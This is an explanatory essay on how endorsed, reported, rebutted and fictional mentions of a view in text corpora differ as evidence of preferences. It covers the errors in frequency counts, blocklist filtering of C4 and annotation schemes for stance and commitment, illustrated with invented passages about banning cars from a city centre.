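# Endorsed, reported, rebutted and fictional views in text as evidence of what people prefer

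## What it could mean for a corpus to contain a preference

A corpus (plural: corpora) is a collection of texts that people treat as data. It can be a few hundred letters from one archive or a sizeable part of the public web. Linguists built corpora long before anyone trained a computer program on them. They wanted to know how often a word occurs, how its use changes over time, or whether a rule in a grammar book matches what people write. Dictionary makers rely on corpora for much the same reasons.

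The largest corpora now exist to train language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. A pretraining corpus is the text from which such a model first learns. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of several whose contents are public. Dolma 3, used to train the open model OLMo 3, is 4.05 terabytes. RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon 2, is 1.68 terabytes, and a version of the Pile without duplicates, used to train Pythia, is 451 gigabytes. Nobody reads a collection of that size in full, so researchers search it with software or draw a sample.

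After pretraining, developers usually train a model on much smaller and more deliberately chosen sets of text. One of these sets for OLMo 3 (810 megabytes) pairs a better answer with a worse one to teach the model which answers people prefer. A pretraining corpus has no such labels, so any preferences it contains are in ordinary text such as restaurant reviews, planning objections, sermons and forum quarrels.

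People look for preferences in a corpus mostly because language models produce opinions, and they want to know where those opinions come from. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) names three groups who shape a model: the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who gave feedback on the model's answers, and the designers. If a model recommends car-free cities whenever someone asks about traffic, any of the three groups could be responsible. We can't tell which from its answers alone, so Ceron and colleagues argue for looking at the training data directly. That is possible only where the data are open, and *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that many commercial developers disclose neither the size nor the source of their training text.

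There are older reasons too. A historian who wants to know what townspeople thought of the motor car in a decade without opinion polls has to rely on old newspapers.

### View, preference, stance, endorsement, mention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent, either a person or a group, prefers one thing to another. A preference therefore concerns value rather than plain fact. It belongs to somebody, unlike the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another, and it makes a comparison, which the word "good" alone does not. A corpus is not an agent and cannot rank anything, though the people who wrote it do. "This corpus contains a preference" must therefore be shorthand for a claim about the texts or about people, and it could stand for several such claims.

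A text can contain a view, which is a statement that something is good, bad, better, or ought to be done, and which a person can accept or reject. The example throughout will be "Cars should be banned from the city centre". The definition uses acceptance and rejection rather than truth and falsity because philosophers disagree about whether value statements state facts, as a statement of the distance to the moon does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out that dispute, but we can ask who accepts the view about cars without settling it.

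A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and a stated view is only evidence of it. Someone who accepts the view about cars presumably ranks a centre empty of cars above a full one, but the sentence stating that view does not list the options. Two people can accept the view with different rankings. One may rank a ban above a toll and a toll above no change, while the other may like the toll best and back the ban only because the council has ruled the toll out. A commuter may enjoy driving to work and still accept the view. Rejecting the view is no more informative about the full ranking, and some people will have no ranking to report. According to the encyclopedia, people in many everyday cases neither have complete preferences nor need them.

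Stance is the position (for, against or neutral) that a named source takes towards a view. The term comes partly from stance detection, a branch of language processing that sorts texts by position. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes the task as finding an author's position on a specified target, and notes that some labelling schemes add a category for texts that ask about the target without taking a side. Stance is easy to confuse with tone. The survey gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. Takanashi remarks in *Stance* that taking a neutral stance is still a way of taking one. Because a stance belongs to a source, a single passage can contain two or three. Someone who writes "my neighbours want the cars out, and they are fools" has recorded both the neighbours' stance and her own.

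An endorsement is a passage in which the author, in their own voice, commits to the view. The idea of commitment comes from the philosophy of assertion. In an abstract listed on PhilArchive, Neri Marsili says that, on an influential view, asserting something involves a commitment to its truth, but that accounts of this commitment are often vague. A rough test is whether readers could fairly hold the author to the words later. If a blogger writes that cars should be banned and then votes against a ban, her readers can ask her to explain herself, but they can't ask the same of a reporter who covered the campaign.

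A mention is a passage in which a view appears without the author committing to it. This is broader than what philosophers usually mean by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) describes the standard contrast between using a name to talk about a person ("Jim went to Paris") and mentioning it to talk about the name ("'Jim' has three letters"), though even this distinction is hard to draw exactly. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) extend the contrast from single words to whole claims, which people may repeat to refute them, report them, teach with them, or put them before a court. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that a speaker can use words in the ordinary way without being committed to them. An actor performing a role is one example. The broader sense of "mention" includes such cases,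 so every passage containing a view is either an endorsement or a mention.

### Eight passages about cars

Here is the view in eight settings, all of them invented.

| Name | Where it stands | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A resident's blog | Cars should be banned from the city centre. I have lived on Bridge Street for ten years and I am sick of the noise. |
| News report | The local paper | Six in ten residents who answered the council's survey think that cars should be banned from the city centre, the council announced on Tuesday. |
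| Direct quotation | A magazine profile | "Cars should be banned from the city centre," says Maria Holt, who runs a bakery on Market Square. |
| Rebuttal | A letter to the editor | People keep telling us that cars should be banned from the city centre. They are wrong. My father cannot walk from the ring road to his dentist. |
| Parody | A humour column | Cars should be banned from the city centre, and so should prams, shoes and anybody in a hurry. Deliveries will come by swan. |
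| Novel's character | A family saga | "Cars should be banned from the city centre," said Ines, and her father laughed until he had to put down his fork. |
| Debate speech | A school debating club that assigns sides by lot | Madam Chair, I say that cars should be banned from the city centre, and banned this year. |
| Grammar exercise | A workbook | Put this sentence into the active voice: Cars should be banned from the city centre. |

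Every passage contains the same eight words in the same order. The passages differ in mode, meaning how they present a view: as endorsed, reported, quoted, rebutted, mocked, fictional or role-played. The grammar exercise fits none of these modes very well, because its author uses the sentence as an example of the passive, and any other passive sentence would have done.

The mode depends partly on information outside the text. The debating club's rule about drawing lots, for example, appears in the club's programme but not in the speech. Without the words "Madam Chair", the speech could pass for a blog post.

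### Four questions in one

Someone who asks "is this preference in the corpus?" may be asking any of four things:

1. Does the view appear in the corpus?
2. Does the text endorse it?
3. Do the authors hold it?
4. Does the wider population hold it?

The eight passages give these answers.

| Passage | View appears? | Text endorses it? | Author holds it? | What it suggests about the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
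| Endorsement | Yes | Yes | Probably | One resident is in favour |
| News report | Yes | No | Unknown | Six in ten of those who answered are in favour |
| Direct quotation | Yes | No | Unknown | One baker is in favour, if the magazine quoted her correctly |
| Rebuttal | Yes | No, it opposes it | Probably not | Some people are in favour, according to an opponent |
| Parody | Yes | No | Probably not | There may be campaigners worth mocking |
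| Novel's character | Yes | No | Unknown | Very little |
| Debate speech | Yes | No | Unknown | A club thought the matter worth arguing over |
| Grammar exercise | Yes | No | Unknown | Nothing |

**Appearing.** This is the weakest condition, and all eight passages meet it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce, whom the encyclopedia's entry on assertion quotes, held that the same proposition can be affirmed, denied, doubted, put as a question or "merely expressed". The letter writer and the blogger are therefore talking about the same view, so a search for the eight words finds both, and a plain count of the results adds supporters to opponents. The view appears even in the grammar exercise. One could object that the exercise contains only a sentence, since nobody in the workbook is considering traffic policy, but any reader can see which view the sentence expresses, and that is enough. A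 search for the eight words would also miss "Give Market Square back to people on foot", which expresses nearly the same view but shares hardly any of the words.

**Endorsing.** Of the eight examples, only the blog post endorses the view. Authors can express a view without endorsing it even when they aren't presenting someone else's words, as the logician Gottlob Frege showed with conditionals. A person who writes "if cars should be banned from the city centre, the night buses will have to run later" makes a claim about buses without saying whether cars should be banned.

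The debate speech is hard to classify in this column because the student says "I" and states the view plainly, with no hint of doubt. The encyclopedia's entry on assertion describes a similar case, in which an actor says on stage that he is in the biology department. His character sincerely asserts this, but the audience is not invited to conclude that the actor believes it. The student is likewise playing an advocate, and a reader who knows that the sides were drawn by lot can tell that the endorsement of the ban belongs to the role and not to the student. Someone who read only the speech would reasonably but wrongly enter "yes" in this column.

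**Authors holding it.** Whether authors hold the preference depends on what they think, which readers can only guess from the text. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a stance as a publicly stated evaluation and an attitude as a private one, and describes the two as imperfectly related. The blogger may be exaggerating, or a bicycle shop may be paying her. Readers still have some reason to take her at her word, so the answer in the table is "probably".

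The opposite error is to assume that writers don't hold a view because they didn't endorse it. The novelist may agree with Ines. The reporter may have answered the council's survey herself and ticked "yes". The workbook's author may have picked that sentence because she walks to work through the fumes. We can't tell from the texts, so the table lists their views as "unknown" rather than "no".

Whether a corpus contains a preference depends on which population is meant, such as the people of one city, the adults of a country, or everyone who writes in English online. A city may well favour a ban that the country around it would vote down. If the population is the residents of this city, the news report provides more evidence than the other seven passages combined, even though it doesn't endorse any view. The blog post is the only endorsement, but it gives the view of just one household on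 Bridge Street. Ranking the passages by how strongly they endorse the view will therefore produce a different order from ranking them by how much they reveal about the city. A view that everyone shares may also appear rarely in text, since few people bother to write, for example, that pedestrians should not be run over.

Which of the four matters depends on why someone is asking. A developer who wants to know how training produced a model's preference for car-free cities has to start with the text, because the model learned from it and had no access to what the writers privately thought. All eight passages are then relevant, including the workbook, though it would be surprising if they all pushed the model in the same direction. A city council that wants to know whether the model's answers resemble its residents' opinions is asking about the population, and a decent survey would serve it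 better than any corpus. Xu and colleagues compare models with pretraining corpora and, separately, with people's survey answers, and a model could match either one without matching the other.

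## How frequency counts mix the modes together

A frequency count is the number of passages in which a view, or words tied to it, appears, whatever the mode. A plain count of search results is one example, and it counts the blogger and the letter writer alike. A frequency count is often the first number people get from a corpus, because a computer can produce it without anyone reading the texts.

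### What the usual methods count

The simplest method is keyword search. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues describe tools they ran on ten corpora, including C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a large collection of English web pages. Their search tool returns the documents that contain a given word or phrase, with the number of times it occurs. A separate counting tool tallies anything a program can recognise across a whole corpus, such as web domains or phone numbers. The search matches only exact strings, so it misses paraphrases. It also counts copies, so a press release that many sites reprint could add hundreds of passages to a total. About half the documents in RedPajama, another of the ten corpora, are duplicates.

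Psychologists more often use word lists. The best known is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which comes from a theory that sorts moral intuitions into five foundations: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) used it in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* to compare the sermons of liberal and conservative pastors. As Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, a program looks up each word of a text in the list and adds one to the matching foundation for each match. If the list files "deceive" under loyalty, loyalty gains a point whether the writer is condemning a liar or boasting about lying. In one case, a 140-word post scored for authority because "refuse" appeared in it once.

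The Personal Values Dictionary does the same for ten values, including security, tradition, hedonism and achievement. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues describe its more than 1,000 terms as a way to count "references" to values, then assume that each reference expresses the author's own value. This assumption is hardest to defend for literary fiction, which was part of their test material, because a novelist who invents a greedy banker may need many words about money and power. The counts correlated consistently with authors' questionnaire answers about themselves for seven of the ten values, but the correlations were between .1 and .4, so the counts accounted for at most 16% of the variation between people on each of those values.

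Word counts for different values are not directly comparable, because some values' word lists contain more common words than others. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) reports that the median achievement term occurs about 18 million times in a large sample of English, and the median hedonism term about 4 million times. An ordinary text would therefore seem to favour achievement over hedonism.

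A third method counts words that occur near each other. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of the words with a positive or negative tone, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. These figures measure which words appear together, so an article that condemns an attack on Arabs would add negative words to the total for "Arab" just as an abusive post would. Similarly, in the invented passages about cars, the blogger writes "sick" near "cars" and the letter writer writes "wrong" near it, so both count against cars, although the letter writer is defending them.

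### The arithmetic

Suppose that somebody reads every passage containing a view and sorts the passages by mode. The frequency count N is the sum of the piles:

N = endorsed + reported + quoted + rebutted + mocked + fictional + role-played + other

"Other" covers the remaining passages, such as the grammar exercise. If a view appears in N passages and the endorsement share, e, is the fraction of them that endorse it, the number of endorsements is e × N. Counting the passages gives N but not e, so if we know only that a view appears in 900 passages, the number of endorsements could be anywhere from 0 to 900.

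People who count views usually want to compare them. For two views V and W:

endorsements of V ÷ endorsements of W = (N_V ÷ N_W) × (e_V ÷ e_W)

The count ratio N_V ÷ N_W is therefore wrong by the factor e_V ÷ e_W. In an invented example, V is "Cars should be banned from the city centre" and W is "Buses should be free".

| Mode | V: ban cars | W: free buses |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 180 | 360 |
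| Reported or quoted | 400 | 180 |
| Rebutted | 250 | 40 |
| All other modes | 70 | 20 |
| Frequency count (N) | 900 | 600 |
| Endorsement share (e) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The car ban appears 1.5 times as often as free buses, but free buses have 360 endorsements to the car ban's 180. Multiplying the count ratio of 1.5 by e_V ÷ e_W, which is one third, gives the true endorsement ratio of 0.5. A pattern like this would not be surprising, because a proposal that makes people angry attracts reporters and opponents, who all have to state it to discuss it, while few people argue against free buses.

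The order reverses whenever the ratio of W's endorsement share to V's is larger than the ratio of V's count to W's. Here the shares differ by a factor of 3 and the counts by only 1.5. A large enough lead in count therefore guarantees a lead in endorsements if the shares are known to fall within a limited range. For example, if we had good reason to think that every view in a corpus has an endorsement share between 0.2 and 0.6, no two shares could differ by more than a factor of 3, and a view with four times as many passages as another would also have more endorsements.

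Elazar and colleagues found a real reversal of this kind in counts of phone numbers. Their program found 505 million apparent phone numbers in The Stack, a corpus of computer code, and 75 million in RedPajama. When they checked 100 matches from each corpus by hand, 9% of those from The Stack were real phone numbers, against 94% of those from RedPajama. The corrected counts were about 45 million for The Stack and 70 million for RedPajama, so the corpus with nearly seven times as many matches had fewer real phone numbers. The share of matches that are real corresponds to the endorsement share for views.

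### Why more text does not help

Such errors don't cancel out in a corpus of billions of words, because a larger corpus reduces only random error. If we treat the 900 and 600 passages as independent random draws from everything people write, the 95% confidence interval for the count ratio runs from about 1.35 to 1.66. With a thousand times as much text and the same mix of modes, the counts become 900,000 and 600,000. The ratio stays at 1.5, and the interval narrows to between 1.495 and 1.505.

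The ratio of endorsements is still 0.5. The larger corpus gives a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the narrow interval may make people trust it more. Making a corpus larger does not in itself bring the endorsement shares of two views closer together, though a larger corpus could have a different mix of modes, for example because it includes more news sites.

Studies of moral language show that results from large counts can be unstable, though mixed modes are only one possible reason. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral language?*, ran two large replications of the sermon study and six extensions to politics, the media and organisations. On average, 30% of the original findings replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller. Wang and Inbar note that in political texts the link between ideology and moral language depended on which dictionary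 researchers used. The small overlap between dictionaries helps explain this. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the original list has nearly 600 words and its successor more than 2,000, but only 281 words are in both. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes a study that compared people's Facebook updates with their questionnaire answers and found that moral words tracked moral concerns better for some foundations than for others.

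### When a count is good enough

Counts give the right ratio if the two views have equal endorsement shares, since e_V ÷ e_W is then 1. Equal shares are most plausible for similar views that appear in the same sort of text, such as views about two dishes in restaurant reviews.

Frequency counts can track one view over time as long as the share of mentions that endorse it stays the same, even if that share is low. If one in ten passages that mention a car ban endorses it every year, and the corpus for each year is equally large, twice the count means twice the endorsements. Counts can mislead when an event changes who is talking. Suppose 100 passages mention the ban in one year and half of them endorse it. The next year the council votes on the ban, 500 passages mention it, and one in ten endorses it. The count has risen fivefold, but there are 50 endorsements in both years.

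A researcher can test either condition fairly easily by drawing 100 passages at random for each view, or for each period, and having someone mark which ones endorse the view. The first page of search results is not a fair sample, and it helps to remove duplicates before drawing. In the invented example, we would expect about 20 endorsements in the sample for V and 60 in the sample for W. Allowing for chance, that puts V's share between roughly 12% and 28% and W's between 50% and 70%, or about 110 to 250 endorsements for V and 300 to 420 for W. These ranges don't overlap, so reading 200 passages is enough to show the reversal.

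A sample of this size is less useful for showing that two shares are equal. With 100 passages for each view and shares near one half, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a finding of no difference may only mean that the sample was small. Readers also mislabel some passages, which requires a separate correction. Some researchers label stance in training corpora before counting.

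Simple counts still have advantages, and one is that they are cheap. Elazar and colleagues estimate that all their analyses of C4 took about 47 hours on one rented machine and cost $443, not including the search index. C4 has about 365 million documents, and a person reading one every minute without stopping would need almost 700 years. Counts are also easy to inspect. Nguyen and colleagues, who argue against word lists, grant that the lists are simple to build, need no training and show exactly which words produced a score. If a post scores for authority because of "refuse", anyone can find the word and object. Another researcher running the same search on the same corpus should also get the same number, whereas two people asked to judge irony may well disagree.

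A count also limits how many passages could endorse a view in a given wording. If 40 passages contain a phrase, at most 40 can endorse the view in those words. A search may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a view appears in a corpus at all, if it includes enough different wordings.

I recommend keeping the count and adding the small labelled sample, because most of the trouble comes from reporting N as if it were e × N.

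### Deleting documents by word count: the case of C4

Counting words has also decided which texts language models learn from. C4 was built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and excludes every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Used as a filter, it amounts to a frequency count with a threshold of one, because a single listed word was enough to remove a document, regardless of why the author used it.

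Dodge and colleagues examined what the filter removed. It cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the deleted documents were much longer than average. Longer texts have more chances to contain a listed word.

They then sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to delete documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive, and some were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The filter caught much of what its makers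 wanted to remove, but it also deleted legislative debates.

The losses also varied by dialect. Using a program that guesses dialect from wording, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They recommended against using blocklists to build corpora from the web.

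Some passages are therefore gone before anyone counts the views in C4. If the filter deleted more reports about same-sex marriage than endorsements of it, or the reverse, the endorsement share in C4 differs from the share on the web, and a search of C4 alone would not reveal the difference. A word list is also a poor way to check for toxic language in a corpus that a word list has already filtered. Elazar and colleagues found toxic language in 0.01% of C4's documents with a word list and in 5.75% with a trained classifier. The same word list flagged about 17% of the documents in two corpora of academic papers, more than in any of the web corpora, presumably because scholars often write about unpleasant subjects.

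Later developers changed their filters but kept using lists. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains and a score for suspicious words in a page's address. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking whole sites when too many of their pages contained forbidden expressions. The developers accepted losing many harmless sites because they cared more about catching the harmful ones.

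*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven filters on sentences or documents that mention real people, using samples of Common Crawl from 2024. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches on a second list, meant for hate speech.

Classifiers removed far less, under 1% of mentions, but they did not flag the same sentences as harmful. One classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. "Quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or other favoured sources, could not replace harm filters. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that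 developers now tend not to release their filtering scripts or results, so outsiders cannot check what a filter removed.

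## Whose view a sentence expresses

Someone who marks a sample of 100 passages for endorsement needs a rule for deciding whose view each one expresses. Logicians, a sociologist and several teams of computational linguists have each worked out part of such a rule.

### Use and mention

The oldest part of this subject is the distinction between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić and colleagues trace it to the logicians Alfred Tarski and W. V. O. Quine. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* came out in 1940.

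Wilson (2012), in *The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* (language about language), gave annotators a way to apply the distinction. He defined a stretch of a sentence as "mentioned language" if the writer produced it to draw attention to a property of those words, either in this one occurrence or in general. The property may be their spelling, meaning or, in a quotation, source. A brief attempt to train annotators on this definition failed, so Wilson gave them a substitution test. The annotator replaces the words with "that name", "that sentence" or something similar and checks whether the meaning survives. "Spain is the name of a European country" passes because "That name is the name of a European country" means the same thing. "Spain is a European country" fails because a name is not a country.

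The workbook exercise about cars also passes the test, because "Put that sentence into the active voice" sets the same task. The blog post fails because a resident who wrote "That sentence. I am sick of the noise" would not have complained about traffic.

Wilson looked for examples in English Wikipedia among words in quotation marks, italics or bold. In a first round, a reader found mentioned language in 171 of 1,339 sentences with such highlighting, about 13%. In later rounds, he kept only highlighted words near a telltale word such as "term" or "call". With a list of 23 telltale words, 1,082 of 1,164 candidates (93%) were mentioned language, compared with 629 of 2,393 (26%) with a list of several thousand. The share depends heavily on the filter, so none of these figures shows how common mention is in English. Wilson cites an earlier study that found some form of metalanguage in about 11%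 of spoken utterances, though its authors admitted their data were noisy.

To check the labels, three more annotators labeled 100 of the candidates. Their agreement averaged 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement fell to 0.61 when the annotators also had to identify the kind of mention.

Nearly all of the 629 examples concern vocabulary: 438 are words discussed as words, 117 are names, and 48 illustrate a spelling or pronunciation. The other 26 are mostly things that somebody said or wrote. The corpus is therefore a good record of how encyclopedia writers introduce terms, but it contains little evidence of how people repeat one another's views.

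### Animator, author and principal

People can use words in the ordinary way and still be speaking for someone else. In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*, Goffman (1981) divided the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary talk one person fills all three roles, so we seldom notice that different people can fill them.

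Goffman's animator, author and principal can be different people, as when an interpreter translates a speech that the speaker had someone else write. The interpreter is the animator of the words the audience hears, the speechwriter composed the original, and the speaker is the principal. Goffman adds that a principal acts in some social capacity, often as part of a "we", and can change capacity without changing anything else, as committee members do when they "change hats". On a council's website, a press officer may choose every word of a page about the car ban, but the council is the principal, and an account that reposts the page is only an animator.

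In *Interactive Footing*, Goodwin (2007) applied these roles to a story told among friends at a meal. Ann recalls a first visit to a couple's new house, where her husband Don asked whether they had picked the wallpaper or had had to accept it. Ann is the animator of the question, and Don is its author and principal. But Ann laughs as she quotes him, and her laughter is her own comment on what he said. It is so mixed in with his words that quotation marks could not separate her part from his. Writers can also comment within a quotation, for example by inserting "[sic]" or an exclamation mark.

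Goodwin also criticises the model for treating listeners as mere types, without the inner complexity that Goffman gives to speakers. Don, sitting next to Ann, laughed silently in time with her and afterwards protested that he had made the remark "so innocuously". A transcript of Ann's story alone would contain none of this. Most written reports likewise give readers only the reporter's version of a remark, and the person who made it has no chance to answer.

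Speakers sometimes deliberately voice a view without presenting it as their own. The Open University discusses an interview in which the interviewer, Bashir, introduced a sensitive point as something "suggested in some newspapers". By crediting the newspapers, he could raise the point without becoming its principal, the person whose view it expresses.

### The source chain, step by step

Goffman noticed that a speaker can report a second speaker, who in turn reports a third. A source chain is the ordered list of speakers through whom a view reaches the reader, starting with the author. In "The mayor said that critics think the ban is unjust," the chain is the author, the mayor and then the critics.

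1. Fix the view. Here it is "The ban is unjust".
2. List the sources from the outside in. They are the author, the mayor and the critics, which we can write as ⟨author, mayor, critics⟩.
3. Remove one layer of reporting at a time, and note what each source commits to.
4. Record each source's stance on the view.

| Source | What this source commits to | Stance on "the ban is unjust" |
|---|---|---|
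| ⟨author⟩ | The mayor said that critics think the ban is unjust | Neutral |
| ⟨author, mayor⟩ | Critics think the ban is unjust | Neutral |
| ⟨author, mayor, critics⟩ | The ban is unjust | For |

The author is wrong if the mayor said no such thing, but not if the ban is fair. The author also assumes that there is a mayor and a ban, or at least a proposed one. The right label for what the sentence expresses is "neutral". We might guess that a mayor who talks about "critics" disagrees with them, but that guess comes from what we know about mayors.

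A small change in wording can change a source's stance on the view being reported. If the mayor says that critics "pretend" the ban is unjust, the mayor opposes that view, while the author stays neutral. Each link in the chain of reporting also adds a chance of error, since we know what the critics think only through the author's account of what the mayor said.

### How annotators record it

The MPQA (Multi-Perspective Question Answering) Opinion Corpus was an early attempt to record such chains. In *Annotating Opinions in the World Press*, Theresa Wilson and Janyce Wiebe describe a scheme for marking "private states" (opinions, beliefs, emotions, sentiment and speculation) in news and other texts. They found that marks on individual expressions also helped annotators judge whether whole sentences were subjective.

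Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008) explain in *From structure to interpretation* that MPQA attaches a nested chain of sources to private states and acts of speech, but allows only one relevant source for each event. That makes it hard to record a disagreement between the mayor and the critics. Their corpus, FactBank, gives an event a separate value for every relevant source. A value combines a degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) with a direction (it happened or it did not). Two further values cover a source who knows whether the event happened when the text does not reveal it, and a source who doesn't know or doesn't commit.

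Their example is "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy." As *Izvestiya*, a Russian newspaper, presents them, the leaders treat it as certain that everything was OK. The newspaper itself is certain that it was not, and the writer of the sentence is uncommitted. The clause "everything was OK" therefore gets three values, and a single label for the sentence would lose at least two of them.

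FactBank consists of 208 news documents, with 8,837 events according to the 2008 description and about 9,500 according to the release documentation, Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009), *FactBank 1.0*. Pairs of linguistics students annotated the documents in three stages. They first identified the words that introduce a source, such as "said" or "believes" (kappa 0.88), then the source itself (0.95), and finally chose the value (0.82). The agreement on values is high for work of this kind, since an earlier project that sorted statements by certainty had reached only 0.15, and 0.41 after its annotators received stricter instructions. Saurí and Pustejovsky examined the disagreements in a tenth of their corpus and found that about two thirds came from sentences that really were ambiguous. Often it was unclear where a report ended. If a sentence ends with "according to an investigator", readers may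 disagree about whether the investigator vouches for all of it or only part.

Disagreement is much more common in *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019), which concentrates on doubtful cases. It contains 1,200 short passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and recorded conversations. Each passage ends with a sentence in which a verb such as "know", "think" or "tell" introduces a clause, and the verb falls under a negation, a question, an "if" or a word like "may". At least eight untrained readers rated each passage for how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) to +3 (certain it is true).

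In two thirds of the 982 passages the researchers analysed, some readers took the speaker to be committed to the clause and others did not. In one conversation about steroids, a speaker says "I didn't know it did that". Five readers gave this a 0, four gave a positive rating and three a negative one. These results don't contradict FactBank's high kappa, because the FactBank annotators had training and written tests, and many of the events they labelled were plainly reported as having happened.

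FactBank and the CommitmentBank both measure how certain a source is that something is true. For views about what is good or ought to happen, the question is slightly different: whether the source accepts the view. A scheme for annotating such views can combine MPQA's coverage of opinions with FactBank's method of giving each source its own value.

### Endorsement defined by the chain

Let V be a view, and let stance(c, V) be the stance of the last source in chain c towards V. Then:

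A passage endorses V if and only if stance(⟨author⟩, V) = for.

Here "author" means Goffman's principal for the passage as a whole, the party whose position the words represent, so the council endorses what its press officer drafts. The stances of people whose views are reported in the passage don't affect what the author endorses. Even if the critics are furious about the ban, the sentence about the mayor doesn't endorse their view.

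The chain also includes roles. In the school debate, the advocate, ⟨student, advocate⟩, supports the ban, while the student, ⟨student⟩, is neutral. Goffman suggests a similar treatment when he writes that if playful mimicry is a form of embedding, stage acting and recitation must be too.

The definition also needs a threshold for weak commitments. A sensible threshold would include views that the author presents as certain or probable and exclude those presented as merely possible, such as "Perhaps cars should be banned". Counting only certain views would be too strict, because FactBank classes "I think it's not going to change" as probable, and many people use "I think" to state their firmest opinions about what ought to be done.

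Annotators can adapt Saurí and Pustejovsky's tests for certainty to check whether an author endorses a view. Saurí and Pustejovsky note that "Iraq has agreed to allow Soviets in Kuwait to leave" can be followed by a statement that the people left or that they stayed, so the sentence leaves their departure open. To test a view, the annotator can add "and that is right" or "but that is wrong", where "that" refers to the view. If both continuations make sense, the author is neutral. If only "and that is right" makes sense, the author has endorsed the view. Both make sense after the sentence about the mayor, whereas "The ban is unjust, but that is wrong" is a contradiction.

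Checking whose view a sentence expresses requires reading the whole passage. A letter writer who says "People keep telling us that cars should be banned from the city centre" could go on to agree or disagree. In this case her next sentence is "They are wrong", which shows that she opposes the ban.

### Hard cases

The sentence "As Smith rightly says, cars should be banned from the city centre" reports that Smith supports the ban, and "rightly" shows that the author does too. An annotator who looks only at "says" will label the sentence as a report and miss the endorsement. Without "rightly", the sentence would still lean towards endorsement, since writers seldom use "as Smith says" to introduce a view they reject. "According to Smith" is more neutral, so readers have to infer the author's view from the surrounding sentences.

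**"So-called."** A shopkeeper who calls a ban "the council's so-called improvement" attributes the word "improvement" to the council without endorsing it. The council is for the ban, and she is presumably against it. But "so-called" does not always express disapproval. In "the so-called inner ring" it may just introduce a local name, much as "called" does in Wilson's example "This is sometimes called tough love". An annotator can safely record that the author hasn't endorsed the description, but should look for further evidence before recording opposition.

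**Rhetorical questions.** "Should cars be banned from the city centre?" is neutral at the top of a council survey. But nobody who asks "How many more children must end up in hospital before we ban cars from the city centre?" could comfortably add "but we shouldn't ban them", so that question counts as endorsing a ban. The grammar of a question doesn't settle such cases. In the CommitmentBank, every reader of "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds" took the speaker to be certain about the wasps. "How do you know the baby was born here?" also contains "know", but it received an average rating of −0.25, close to complete uncertainty.

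A presupposition is a claim that a sentence relies on without stating it. "The council still hasn't realised that cars should be banned from the city centre" states only that the council has failed to realise something, but it presupposes that cars should be banned. Continuing with "but that is wrong" would be very odd, so the author has endorsed the ban without asserting it. This is a reason to define endorsement by commitment rather than assertion. An annotator who looked only for direct statements would miss this common way of expressing a view. It may also be a persuasive way, because a reader who wants to object has to raise the subject first.

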